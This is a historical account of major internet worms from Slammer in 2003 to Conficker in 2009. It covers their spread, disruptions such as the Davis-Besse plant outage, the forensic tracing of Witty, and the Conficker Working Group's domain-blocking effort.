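Many other owners did not know that they had a database server. CERT/CC warned that the flaw affected every product that included MSDE. On the day of the outbreak, an operator was surprised to see infected machines on what looked like home broadband lines. In *Level3 routing issues?*, Morrow (2003), an engineer at the provider UUNET, explained that the vulnerable component also came with Visio 2000, a diagramming program, and a few other products. Microsoft told people who were unsure to search their disks for a file called sqlservr.exe. The web server that Code Red attacked was part of Windows,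 but MSDE came with other programs, and owners first had to know which ones contained it.

A firewall that blocked outside requests to UDP port 1434, which Slammer used, would have protected even unpatched machines, and few networks needed to accept such requests. Weaver and colleagues reasoned that any server infected in the first few minutes must have been reachable through its firewall, and they listed permissive firewalls among the main weaknesses the worm exposed.

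### Disruption by traffic alone

Slammer caused damage by sending packets as fast as it could. It carried no payload and did not delete or steal data. Restarting an infected machine removed it from memory.

Richards (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, described a customer's machine that normally sent a quarter of a megabit a second but suddenly began sending 70 megabits a second. At another company, Leber (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, saw traffic rise by several hundred megabits a second on each of a number of switches. One operator set up a filter and found that 94 percent of the packets reaching it belonged to the worm.

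A single infected server could cut off a whole site, including its uninfected computers, because it could send far more traffic than most sites' outgoing lines could carry. A company with a 1.5-megabit-per-second line lost its connection once a machine inside sent about 400 scans a second, a tenth of the early average. Routers and switches also failed because they had to handle an enormous number of small packets, each to a new destination, which probably exhausted their memory or processors. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department crashed, and staff had to reset them after removing the infected machines.

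These failures affected services that most people would not have associated with the internet. In Bellevue, a city near Seattle, the terminals that 911 operators used to enter call data stopped working. Bassill writes in *SQL Slammer* that the worm disrupted the routing of the calls, which would be much more serious. Moore and colleagues, whose account is more specific, mention only the terminals.

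Bank of America's cash machines depended on a network that the worm flooded. New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* reports that most of the bank's 13,000 machines were unusable, while Moore and colleagues refer to "portions" of the network. They also list canceled flights and interference with elections, but give no details. Only Bassill, on a personal website, identifies the airline as Continental. Bassill writes that its check-in systems could not process passengers for several hours and that the backlog delayed flights. This account is plausible, but the length of the failure needs a better source.

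South Korea had about 8,800 of the recorded addresses, more than any country except the United States. The worm arrived there on a Saturday afternoon, and the authorities at first suspected a coordinated attack on the country's telecommunications. On Sunday the information minister, Lee Sang-Chul, spoke of a "total internet breakdown", according to New Scientist.

Elsewhere, Weaver and colleagues found that the backbones, the internet's long-distance links, "generally kept up", and several of their monitoring points continued to receive probes at the full rate. But Slammer disturbed the wider internet more than the worms of 2001 had. In a message to the operators' list, an engineer who had looked at routing data from MIT judged that it had hit harder and faster than Nimda, with a more drastic effect on the tables that routers use to direct traffic. One of the 13 root servers, on which the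 internet's system of names depends, also disappeared for a time, though its operators may have withdrawn it themselves.

### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The best-documented case is the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its findings in a notice to other plants (NRC, 2003). The worm flooded the site's network on 25 January, and by morning the computers had slowed down. By 4:50 p.m. local time the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, which shows operators the most important measurements from the reactor, and the system was out for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. the plant process computer had also failed, and it stayed down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

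The company that ran the plant, FirstEnergy, had a firewall that blocked port 1434. But a consultant's firm had its own line into the corporate network, behind the firewall, and the worm came in that way from the consultant's infected server. It then spread from the corporate network to the plant's, since there was no firewall between them. In February 2002 the NRC had warned operators about connections of this kind. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers had also never heard of the patch. (The NRC dates it to 10 July 2002, but Microsoft released a different SQL Server patch that day.)

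The outage had no safety consequence. It did not affect the systems that control the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. The rules required plants to isolate safety systems or let them only send data outward, according to a later NRC statement summarized by OODA Loop (2003). The display system also had an analog backup that kept working, according to OODA Loop's summary of the SecurityFocus article that made the incident public. The reactor held no fuel, and the plant had been shut since February 2002, when workers found a large hole in the reactor's lid.

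Edward Markey, a member of Congress, objected in a letter to the NRC's chairman that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants" (Markey, 2003). He asked how a safety monitoring system could be irrelevant to safety, and suggested that regulators had introduced it because monitoring had failed at Three Mile Island in 1979. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators used the two systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but that neither formally counted as safety equipment.

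At a running plant, the separate controls and the analog backup would still have been available, so the worm could not have caused an accident by itself. But it could have made one harder to manage, and the NRC acknowledged that losing the two systems had burdened the operators even though the plant was idle. The NRC sent its notice to other plants on 29 August, seven months after the infection and a week after an earlier letter from Markey.

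FirstEnergy removed the worm by shutting down the server, then installed the patch and put a firewall between the two networks. It also began keeping a record of all outside connections.

### Filtering after the infections

Operators did not at first recognise the outbreak as a worm, and the discussion on their mailing list began with a question about routing problems at Level 3, a large provider. At 06:19, about 50 minutes after the worm started, a participant reported packets from all over the world arriving at port 1434. At 06:32 *New worm / port 1434?* (Vig, 2003) reported a new worm attacking SQL Server. Pete Ashdown replied at 07:03, advising operators to block the port in both directions. Nine minutes later *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!* (Bacarella, 2003) gave the same advice to several other lists.

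Official warnings took much longer. The British government's response team issued an alert timed at 13:50, which AusCERT reprinted in *ESB-2003.0054* (2003). The email containing CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) is timed at 17:01, eleven and a half hours after the outbreak began.

Moore and colleagues write that many sites were filtering the port within an hour. Weaver and colleagues, the same group of people, say that a substantial response began after two to three hours. Either would be quick for a Friday night in the United States. The messages on the operators' list fit the later time better, though some sites evidently acted on their own before anyone had identified the worm.

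Filtering reduced the traffic and restored many sites' connections, but it prevented almost no infections because the earliest filters went up long after the worm had reached nearly every machine it could. Bradner thought that probably nothing anyone did that night had saved a single machine. The owners who escaped infection had installed the patch or closed the port beforehand. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defenses could act in time against a worm this fast.

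Even the filters' limited success depended on luck, because Slammer's packets were easy to recognize and hardly anyone needed port 1434 for traffic between networks. Kaufman (2003), in *Level3 routing issues?*, contrasted this with Code Red, which used port 80, a port that providers could not block without also blocking their customers' web traffic. If Slammer had attacked web servers or the servers that look up internet names, a general block might have done more harm than the worm.

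The flood of traffic also alerted people to the worm. Moore and colleagues estimated that if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to work out what had happened and might never have found many of the infected machines.

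## Blaster, Witty and Sasser, 2003–2004

SQL Server owners had six months to install the patch that would have stopped Slammer. The next large scanning worms left much less time. Blaster appeared 26 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and Sasser appeared 17 days after the patch for its flaw. Witty began to spread the day after the flaw it used became public.

| Worm | Flaw and patch announced | Worm appeared | Gap |
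|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 day |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days |

The time between a flaw's disclosure and the worm that exploited it did not shrink steadily. Code Red's first version had taken 24 days in 2001, and Blaster was no quicker. Only Witty left a careful owner almost no time to act. Blaster and Sasser differed from earlier worms more in what they attacked than in how soon they appeared. Code Red needed a web server and Slammer a database server, but Blaster and Sasser exploited services that ran on ordinary Windows computers.

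### Blaster

The flaw was a buffer overflow in Remote Procedure Call (RPC), the Windows service that lets a program on one computer use functions on another. Lecture slides from ICIR (2005), an internet research center in Berkeley, describe the service as "ubiquitous across Windows". A group called Last Stage of Delirium had found the flaw, which affected Windows NT 4.0, 2000 and XP.

Nobody had published a working attack when Microsoft released the patch. By 26 July a researcher, HD Moore, had posted one on a public mailing list. Blaster's author copied code directly from it but took another 16 days to release the worm. Before the announcement, a network telescope covering one address in 256 recorded between four and ten computers a day scanning for the service. Afterwards it recorded between 100 and 300, with a jump each time somebody released a new attack tool.

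A machine infected with Blaster chose a starting address, at random 60 percent of the time and otherwise near its own, and then worked upward through the addresses in order, 20 at a time. It also guessed whether each target ran Windows XP or Windows 2000, choosing XP four times out of five. A wrong guess could crash the service and make the target restart, so a machine that kept shutting down was not necessarily infected. Restarting a machine had removed Code Red and Slammer, but Blaster ran again each time the machine started.

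In the first few hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes, faster than Code Red but far slower than Slammer. The telescope's count peaked at nearly 15,000 addresses in one hour and about 106,000 in a day. The count began falling within eight hours of the start, then halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days as people patched machines, disconnected them or filtered the traffic.

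The total is much less certain. DShield counted 208,000 addresses at its peak, against about 7,000 before the outbreak. Microsoft said its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004 alone. Neither the telescope nor DShield recorded any attempts from nearly 95 percent of the internet's networks, and the researchers who compared them could not say why. Blaster's scanning method may explain part of the difference between the counts. A worm that picks every address at random soon hits a large telescope, but one that works through addresses in order may never reach it. The count of 106,000 is therefore a minimum. Microsoft's figure suggests a total in the millions, although some of those machines may have caught the worm months after August.

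Blaster was also programmed to flood windowsupdate.com, an address people used to get patches, with connection requests from Saturday 16 August. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that the attack proved harmless. The address only forwarded visitors to Microsoft's real update site, so Microsoft could withdraw it without losing the site. The White House had avoided Code Red's attack in a similar way.

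The 19 research universities in one survey spent an average of nearly $300,000 each in five weeks cleaning up after Blaster and its variants.

Police never found Blaster's original author. They did arrest Jeffrey Lee Parson, a teenager in Minnesota who had changed a few details of the worm and released his variant on 13 August. He faced much the same criminal charges as the original author would have, and in January 2005 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

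Blaster was still spreading a year later. In August and September 2004 the telescope recorded more than 200,000 infected addresses, though never more than 4,100 in a day. A computer whose address changed could be counted more than once over the two months, so the researchers also counted blocks of 256 neighboring addresses and found infected computers in about 90,000 of them. The numbers rose during working hours and were highest on Mondays, which suggests that people switched the infected computers off at night and on weekends.

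Few of these machines had stayed infected since the outbreak. Of the addresses recorded in 2004, 99.5 percent had not appeared in August 2003, and 73 percent of them had no match even when the researchers compared blocks of 256 addresses. The worm was apparently moving to new hosts as owners cleaned or discarded the old ones. Microsoft's removal tool made little difference to the telescope's count, perhaps because people who ignored an infection for a year did not download it. According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005, but few of them were on Windows XP machines with the service pack that turned the firewall on by default.

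### Welchia, the worm that installed the patch

On Monday 18 August, a week after Blaster, somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi, a worm meant to undo it. Welchia used the same RPC flaw as Blaster and an older one in Microsoft's web software. If Blaster was present, Welchia deleted it. It then downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. It also searched for more machines to infect.

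That search caused much of the trouble. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* says the worm slowed networks because infected machines scanned constantly and because many computers in one organization tried to download the patch at the same time. If the patch were one megabyte and 1,000 office computers shared a line of 1.5 megabits per second, the downloads would take about an hour and a half, even with no other traffic.

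Air Canada was among the first large victims. On Tuesday morning the worm disrupted its Toronto call center and its check-in systems across the country, and staff had to check passengers in by hand, according to the Associated Press's *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. Long lines formed in Vancouver. In Calgary employees shared the computers that still worked, and most flights left about 25 minutes late, according to a news story copied to the network operators' mailing list (NANOG, 2003). The worm did not reach the systems that handled flight operations. The airline was still recovering from the previous week's blackout.

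CBS News reported that Welchia also interfered with Kentucky's computers for vehicle registration, Medicaid, food stamps and child support. A state official said the worm did no real harm to a PC but could make it too slow to use. Welchia disabled Windows-based cash machines at two financial institutions and may have been the worm that stopped CSX's trains on 20 August.

The US Navy had the patch but had not yet installed it when Welchia reached its new intranet, which the contractor EDS ran and had recently called the most secure network in government. Earlier patches had caused problems, so the Navy tested each one before installing it. It had been testing this one for about a month and was preparing to install it that week. The Navy's antivirus software recognized Blaster and kept it out, but Welchia was a different program. It arrived at 3:05 on Monday afternoon, according to a Navy spokeswoman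 in IT World Canada, and Symantec, the antivirus supplier, had no update for it until that night.

By the time the update came, thousands of computers were infected. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped for 50,000 PCs on a network of about 97,000 users. EDS described only intermittent delays to email and shared drives, and denied early reports that the network had gone down. Both accounts can be true, because the desktops kept working while the worm disrupted traffic between them. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) called the infection the first successful outside attack on the network. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty that he wished the Navy had sent out the patch two days earlier.

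Testing a patch for a month before installing it is risky, but the delay had done no harm with most earlier patches, so it does not show that the Navy was careless. The antivirus software had also made the delay look safer than it was, because it blocked one known worm but left a flaw that the next worm could still exploit.

Antivirus experts objected on principle to worms that repair computers, because such worms enter other people's machines without permission. Welchia showed that they also cause practical problems. A repair worm finds machines by the same scanning that makes a harmful worm disruptive. It installs the patch even if an organization is still testing it, the machine controls a cash dispenser, or a thousand neighboring machines are downloading the same file. Its author cannot slow it down after releasing it. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reports that Welchia in some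 cases caused nearly as many problems as Blaster, and a Symantec director told CBS News that it was making the cleanup after Blaster harder.

Welchia's problems don't count against automatic patching in general, because a vendor can spread downloads over several days, stop if a patch breaks something, and leave out owners who want to test first. Welchia could do none of these things, and it also failed to get rid of Blaster.

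### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Three days after Blaster appeared, a power failure that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. People suspected the worm because of the timing and because the company at the center of the failure, FirstEnergy, owned the idle Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which Slammer had infected in January. It was plausible that a worm could interfere with a power system. An industry report on Slammer had found that the worm, though it caused no outages, blocked commands that operated other power utilities.

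FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their lines were failing because the alarm software in their control room had stopped working. In *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, the security expert Schneier (2003) argued that Blaster might have contributed to this failure. He accepted that the worm had not touched the computers that generated and delivered power, but pointed out that the computers around them had failed one after another. The alarm software stopped at 2:14 p.m., several remote consoles failed six minutes later, the main server failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. In *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure*, he asked whether this did not sound like a worm spreading through the company's computers.

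FirstEnergy's control system was not based on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it. But readers of the website NewsForge suggested that the worm's traffic might have disabled the control room's Unix computers without infecting them, according to *Did Blaster worm play a role in August 14 blackout?*. A FirstEnergy spokeswoman replied that she believed the control network was separate from the corporate one. Her reply left some doubt, because Slammer had crossed from one network to the other at Davis-Besse.

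GE Energy, which made the alarm software, found a better explanation. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE's engineers searched about a million lines of code and eventually reproduced the failure in a Florida laboratory by slowing the system down while feeding it alarms. The software had a race condition, an error that let two processes write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

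The bug also explains the sequence of failures that made Schneier suspicious. With the alarm program stuck, unprocessed events piled up until the server failed 27 minutes later. The backup server took over and failed too. A monitoring program at the regional grid operator was also down that afternoon, for an unrelated reason. An engineer had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error and gone to lunch without switching them back on. FirstEnergy's lines were sagging into trees that the company had not trimmed. By the time a dispatcher realized at 3:42 p.m. that the alarms were not working, three major lines had gone out of service.

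The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, in April 2004. It found no evidence that worms or viruses had affected the power generation and delivery systems of the companies directly involved. The investigators relied on interviews and on a government study that looked for a correlation between Blaster's traffic and the outage. They decided they did not need to examine logs from routers, firewalls and the control systems themselves. That was a strange decision, because those logs would have been the most direct evidence of worm traffic.

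Blaster may still have made it harder for utilities to follow the failure once it was under way. Gary Seifert, a researcher at an Energy Department laboratory in Idaho, said that the worm had slowed communications lines between utilities' data centers that day. The control systems were unaffected, Seifert said in *Blaster worm linked to severity of blackout* (2003), but the data they received from other networks arrived late, which "certainly compounded the problems". However, the bug that GE reproduced is enough to explain why FirstEnergy's operators missed the beginning of the failure.

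Ontario's commissioner of public safety told CBS News that Blaster had affected some of the computers used in the emergency response afterwards and was making the job more difficult.

### Witty

Witty attacked BlackICE and RealSecure, firewalls and intrusion detectors made by the American company Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected passing traffic for signs of an attack. One module analyzed messages from the chat program ICQ and copied each packet that looked like one into a fixed amount of memory, without checking that it fitted. The worm could therefore infect a computer when the module inspected its packet, even if no program on the computer was expecting an ICQ message.

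The security firm eEye found the flaw that Witty exploited on 8 March 2004 and announced it together with ISS on 18 March. Witty began to spread at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time the next day, a Friday. In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked it with the network telescope in San Diego and estimated that it infected at most 12,000 computers, nearly all within 45 minutes.

Witty, like Slammer, fitted in one UDP packet, and each infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed. Witty also destroyed data, which Slammer did not. After every 20,000 packets, it chose one of eight disk numbers at random. If the machine had a disk with that number, the worm overwrote 65 kilobytes at a random place on it, then resumed sending.

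How fast a disk deteriorated depended mainly on the network card. About half the infected machines had 100-megabit cards, which could send 20,000 of Witty's packets in under two seconds. If the machine had only one disk, one in eight attempts to overwrite a block succeeded, so the worm overwrote one about every 14 seconds. With a 10-megabit card, the interval was more than two minutes. At the faster rate, the worm would have damaged only about 200 megabytes in 12 hours, but the damage was scattered and eventually hit something Windows needed. After 12 hours, half the infected machines had stopped sending packets. Shannon and Moore believed this was mainly because the worm had crashed them.

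Witty has been called the first widely spread internet worm with a destructive payload, which is true only if email worms are excluded. ILOVEYOU, an email worm, had overwritten people's pictures four years earlier.

The Witty outbreak is important partly because it had so few victims. Slammer's scanning speed had already implied that uncommon software no longer protected its users, and Witty was the first worm to confirm this in so small a population.

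Witty also undermined the usual advice to install security software. Many of Code Red's and Slammer's victims had not known that they were running the vulnerable program. Witty's victims had chosen to install the protection that exposed their disks to damage, often at their own expense. Shannon and Moore concluded that "the patch model for Internet security has failed spectacularly". That is fair for Witty, since hardly anyone can be expected to read an announcement on Thursday and update every machine by Friday evening. It is too strong for Blaster, because the patch worked and owners had 26 days to install it.

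Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, thought the figure of 12,000 was too low because many machines had corrupted themselves before they could send much traffic, and others sat behind additional firewalls that hid them from the telescope. Shannon and Moore were more concerned that the figure could be too high, because machines whose addresses change can be counted more than once. Neither effect has been measured, so 12,000 is a good estimate, but only an estimate, of the number of infected machines visible from outside.

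### Tracing Witty to its source

The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds of the outbreak and 160 after half a minute, before the count settled into the usual curve. A single infected host scanning at random could not have found so many so quickly. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had either used a hit list, a list of vulnerable machines prepared in advance, or had already controlled the first victims.

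Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, got much more out of the same packets by recovering the worm's random numbers. Witty calculated each number X from the one before by a standard formula:

X(next) = (214,013 · X + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

Witty built each target address from the first halves of two successive 32-bit numbers and took the target port from the first half of a third. One recorded packet therefore revealed half of the first number, and a computer could try all 65,536 possible values for the other half. In the researchers' tests, exactly one value also produced the correct first halves of the next two numbers. They could then run the worm's number-generating formula forwards or backwards to reconstruct packets that had never reached the telescope.

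From this, the researchers could calculate when an infected computer had last been switched on, because the worm periodically restarted its sequence from the number of milliseconds since then. They could tell how many disks the computer had from which of the worm's attempts to open one succeeded. They also found a mistake in the way the worm joined halves of two numbers to make each address. About 10 percent of internet addresses never came up as targets, while an equal number came up twice as often as the rest.

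One machine did not follow the formula. Its target addresses always repeated their first two numbers, in the pattern A.B.A.B, and its packets were all the same size. Kumar and colleagues argued that the attacker had launched the worm from this computer, using a separate and poorly tested program. They traced it to a European internet provider and gave the address to the police. Researchers had never before identified the source of a major scanning worm in this way, but nobody has been publicly named as the worm's author.

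They also found that 135 of the infected machines belonged to one US military installation, and that 110 of them appeared in the first ten seconds. This looked like a hit list aimed at a military base. All the machines had restarted 29 days before the attack, perhaps when somebody installed the ISS software. The three researchers speculated that the attacker was an ISS insider, because the attacker evidently knew about the installation and had produced a worm within a day of the announcement.

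Errata Security (2014) offered an explanation that requires neither a hit list nor an insider. Some ISS products inspected all the traffic on a network link, whatever its destination, so a detector covering 65,536 addresses was 65,536 times as likely to receive a random copy of the worm as a computer with one address. The address range in question belonged to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which monitored networks for the rest of the Army. Its detectors would have been infected by chance almost at once.

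Errata Security's main evidence is the padding at the end of Witty's packets. The worm varied their length and filled the extra space with whatever was next to the worm in memory. The launching program sent just the worm's 647 bytes, but infected machines sent at least 768. Each machine that the attacker infected directly must therefore have added at least 121 bytes of its own, which all its descendants passed on. A hit list of 100 machines should have left about 100 different patterns, but the packets contained only two.

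Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected passive monitoring. By their reconstruction, many of the early victims had started scanning before the worm sent any packets to the 65,536 addresses around their own. But this test works only if a detector watches the addresses next to its own. According to Errata Security, the Army placed its detectors on other bases' networks and gave them Fort Huachuca's addresses only so it could manage them. If so, the researchers checked the wrong addresses.

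The accidental explanation also clears up a puzzle about the launching machine. Kumar and colleagues thought its scanning had been useless because none of the infected machines had an address of the form A.B.A.B, so they inferred that it must have gone through a hit list first. But a detector could be infected if it watched a network containing such an address, and every block of 65,536 addresses contains one.

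The accident is the more convincing explanation, although it rests partly on one blogger's knowledge of how the Army arranged its network. It weakens some confident claims about the worm's author. An article in the magazine *;login:*, quoted by jmason.ie (2004), called Witty's author the first to combine skill with "substantial malice", and inferred from the 110 machines infected at the start that the author probably had ties to the criminal underground. If the attacker infected only two machines directly, that inference fails. The payload is clearly malicious, but the evidence of skill is mixed. The author wrote a compact, working worm very quickly, but misused the random numbers and left a faulty launching program running where researchers could find it.

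### Sasser

Sasser resembled Blaster more than Witty. It exploited a buffer overflow in the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service, the part of Windows that checks logins, and it spread by scanning, without anyone opening a message. Microsoft released the patch on 13 April 2004, and the worm appeared on Friday 30 April. It deleted nothing, but it could crash the service, which made Windows restart. For many victims, the repeated restarts were the only damage.

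Sasser interrupted some essential services when people returned to work. Britain's coastguard lost its electronic mapping for several hours and used paper charts. The Finnish bank Sampo closed its 130 branches, at least partly as a precaution, so the closures are weak evidence of how many of its machines were infected.

The evidence is weaker for two transport failures often attributed to Sasser. Delta Air Lines canceled and delayed flights after a computer failure on 1 May, and trains in Sydney stopped that weekend when drivers lost contact with signal staff. Press reports linked both failures to the worm. The timing fits, but it also fit for Blaster and the blackout, so Sasser's role in the two transport failures is better treated as suspected than established.

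Police identified Sasser's author within about a week. In November 2003 Microsoft had set aside $5 million in rewards for information about people who released worms and viruses. In early May 2004 informants in Germany asked the company about a reward. On 7 May police arrested Sven Jaschan, a student who had just turned 18, in a village in Lower Saxony. He admitted writing Sasser and the Netsky family of email worms.

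Microsoft paid two informants $250,000 after Jaschan's conviction in July 2005. The court tried him as a juvenile because he had written the worm before he turned 18, and gave him a 21-month suspended sentence. The reward worked because he had told people what he was doing. Microsoft had offered the same sum for information on who wrote Blaster and Sobig, but never paid those rewards.

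## Conficker, 2008–2009

Conficker began to spread on 21 November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 29 days earlier. It was the first scanning worm on that scale since Sasser in 2004. It infected several million computers and joined them into a botnet, a set of machines that one operator controls remotely. The botnet never carried out the large attack that many people feared, and most of the documented costs came from removing the worm.

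### An emergency patch

The flaw was a buffer overflow in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Attackers knew about it before Microsoft had a fix. Chinese hackers were reportedly selling a $37.80 tool that exploited it, according to Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, an SRI International analysis of the worm. Microsoft normally released patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it issued this one on Thursday 23 October and warned that a worm could use the flaw.

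Conficker appeared 29 days after its patch, about as soon as Code Red and Blaster had appeared after theirs. PCs that installed updates automatically were safe from the network attack. But the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the fullest account of the response.

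Some organizations had decided against automatic patching because they worried that a patch might disrupt their systems. Porras and colleagues give a Sheffield hospital as an example. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that many users of pirated Windows switched updates off for fear of disabling their copy, although Microsoft said it supplied security updates for pirated copies too.

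Before the outbreak, the network telescope in San Diego usually recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 addresses an hour scanning for the Windows service. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) puts the first likely Conficker scan at 01:44 UTC on 21 November. By late afternoon the same day, the count had reached 114,911 addresses an hour.

Like Slammer and Witty, Conficker had a mistake in how it picked random addresses. Its random scans could reach only a quarter of all internet addresses, which gave Aben a way to see how it was spreading. Ordinarily, about 25 percent of scanning addresses lay in that quarter. In the first few hours of the outbreak, over 70 percent of new scanning addresses did, so random scanning must have found most of the early victims. The share then fell slowly, partly because the worm also spread in other ways, such as by searching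 the local networks of infected machines.

### Passwords and USB drives

A second version, Conficker B, appeared on 29 December with two more ways to spread. It tried more than 240 common passwords on shared folders elsewhere in the network. It also copied itself to USB drives. When somebody plugged one into another computer, Windows showed an option that ran the worm but was labelled to look like the usual one for opening a folder.

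Microsoft's patch did not stop the worm from spreading through USB drives or shared folders with weak passwords. A folder with the password "123456" was open to the worm even on a fully updated computer, and an employee could carry an infected drive past any firewall. An organization that had patched nearly all its computers could therefore still catch the worm from one drive or one computer it had missed, and the worm could then reach patched computers through their shared folders. The Rendon Group reports that USB drives brought the worm into some US government computers that it would not otherwise have reached.

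USB drives also reinfected cleaned computers when people saved their files to a drive before the cleaning and copied them back afterward. Conficker B made cleaning harder by disabling antivirus programs and blocking security updates, so owners often had to download the removal tool on another computer.

### A new list of names every day

Earlier botnets typically looked for instructions at a few dozen fixed domain names, which researchers could find in the code and have blocked. Conficker instead calculated a new list every day. Every infected machine put the date through the same formula, so they all produced the same 250 random-looking names.

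The author could calculate the list in advance, register one of the domain names and leave a program there. Infected machines would find the program and run it if it carried the author's digital signature. Anyone else who registered a name could count the machines that visited but could not control them.

Researchers soon worked out the formula and could also produce the lists ahead of time. But they had to block every name, because the author needed only one to stay open. The first version used five endings, or top-level domains: .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Conficker B had a separate daily list of 250 names and added the endings .cn, .ws and .cc, so the defenders had to block 500 names a day.

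Conficker C, which researchers identified in late February 2009, generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them belonging to countries. (Microsoft called this version D because it had used C for an intermediate one.) Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, which limited what the worm's author gained from the longer list. With the old lists, the author could use a single missed name to reach every infected machine that was online. With the new list, one missed name would let the author reach about 1 percent of the machines that day, and ten would raise that to just under 10 percent.

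The longer list mainly increased the number of organizations that had to cooperate. Each top-level domain has a registry that keeps its list of names, and only that registry can reliably block a registration. Conficker C could also bypass the registries, because infected machines could pass updates directly to each other. Some researchers thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep the defenders busy.

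### The Conficker Working Group

The security firm FireEye had already tried registering a botnet's domain names before its operators could. It used the tactic in November 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the names and the operators regained control.

The effort against Conficker nearly ended the same way. In January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). Piscitello worked for ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial help on 28 January, and Microsoft approached Neustar, the registry for .biz, around the same time. ICANN agreed to waive its fees and said nobody had asked it to do so before.

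By coincidence, ICANN had arranged a conference in Atlanta on threats to the domain name system. On 3 February its staff met there with Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the three companies that ran the five original top-level domains. China's registry soon agreed to block the .cn names. It reportedly also took over names that already had owners, without first checking who the owners were. On 12 February Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. By then the group had secured every name for the next ten days. It pointed the names at servers called sinkholes, which recorded the address of each infected machine that visited.

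Conficker C appeared within weeks, and the group had until 1 April to persuade more than 100 registries to help. ICANN had never contacted them all in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries wanted a court order, which was impractical because the list of domains changed daily. One accused ICANN of threatening it, and a few said their country's rules prevented them from helping. The great majority cooperated.

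Some of the domain names Conficker generated already belonged to someone. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and visits from millions of infected computers could have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's servers. Working without any regulator's oversight, members investigated such names every day and asked registries to take down the suspicious ones. In a few cases they shut down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

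The group also missed a few names. The Rendon Group gives two dates for the misses, 10 and 17 March, but elsewhere counts three missed names. The third may explain a first wave of upgrades to Conficker C on 5 March. Altogether, nearly a million machines moved to the new version. Most members were volunteers with other jobs and had little time to check the lists twice. Several thought later that two or three paid staff might have prevented the mistakes.

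The Rendon Group, a consultancy, interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group for the US Department of Homeland Security. All but one said the group had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in slowing the worm and keeping its author from launching a major attack. They described the effort to clean infected computers in terms such as "absolute failure", and at least five million machines still had the worm. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government had paid for SRI's research. Another thought that Zeus, a program criminals used for theft, had spread so widely partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

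The members' claim to have prevented an attack is hard to test, because they were judging their own work and nobody knows whether the author had planned one. They did keep most of the machines infected with the first two versions out of the author's reach, a real achievement for volunteers. Piscitello concluded that the method "does not scale". An author can lengthen the list of domains by changing a few lines of code, and the defenders then have to persuade another hundred organizations.

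### 1 April 2009

Researchers had found from Conficker C's code that on 1 April infected machines would begin checking the list of 50,000 names for instructions. Newspapers and television, including the program *60 Minutes*, treated this as the day of a possible attack, though the worm's author could leave instructions on any later day and had good reason to avoid one when everybody was watching. The working group gave reporters a list of questions and answers that said it expected no major event. On the day, the machines found nothing, because the group had blocked all the names.

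About a week later, the author updated the Conficker C machines despite the blocked domain names, by passing a new program from one machine to another. The author, or whoever was renting the botnet, used it for ordinary fraud. Before removing itself on 3 May, the new program installed Waledac, which sent spam, and a fake antivirus program meant to frighten people into paying between $50 and $100.

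Asghari and colleagues report that in 2011 police in several countries arrested people linked to this fraud, which had taken $72 million from nearly a million buyers. Conficker can have brought in only a small part of that. Just over a million addresses showed Conficker C infections in April 2009, so nearly every owner would have had to pay to account for the full $72 million.

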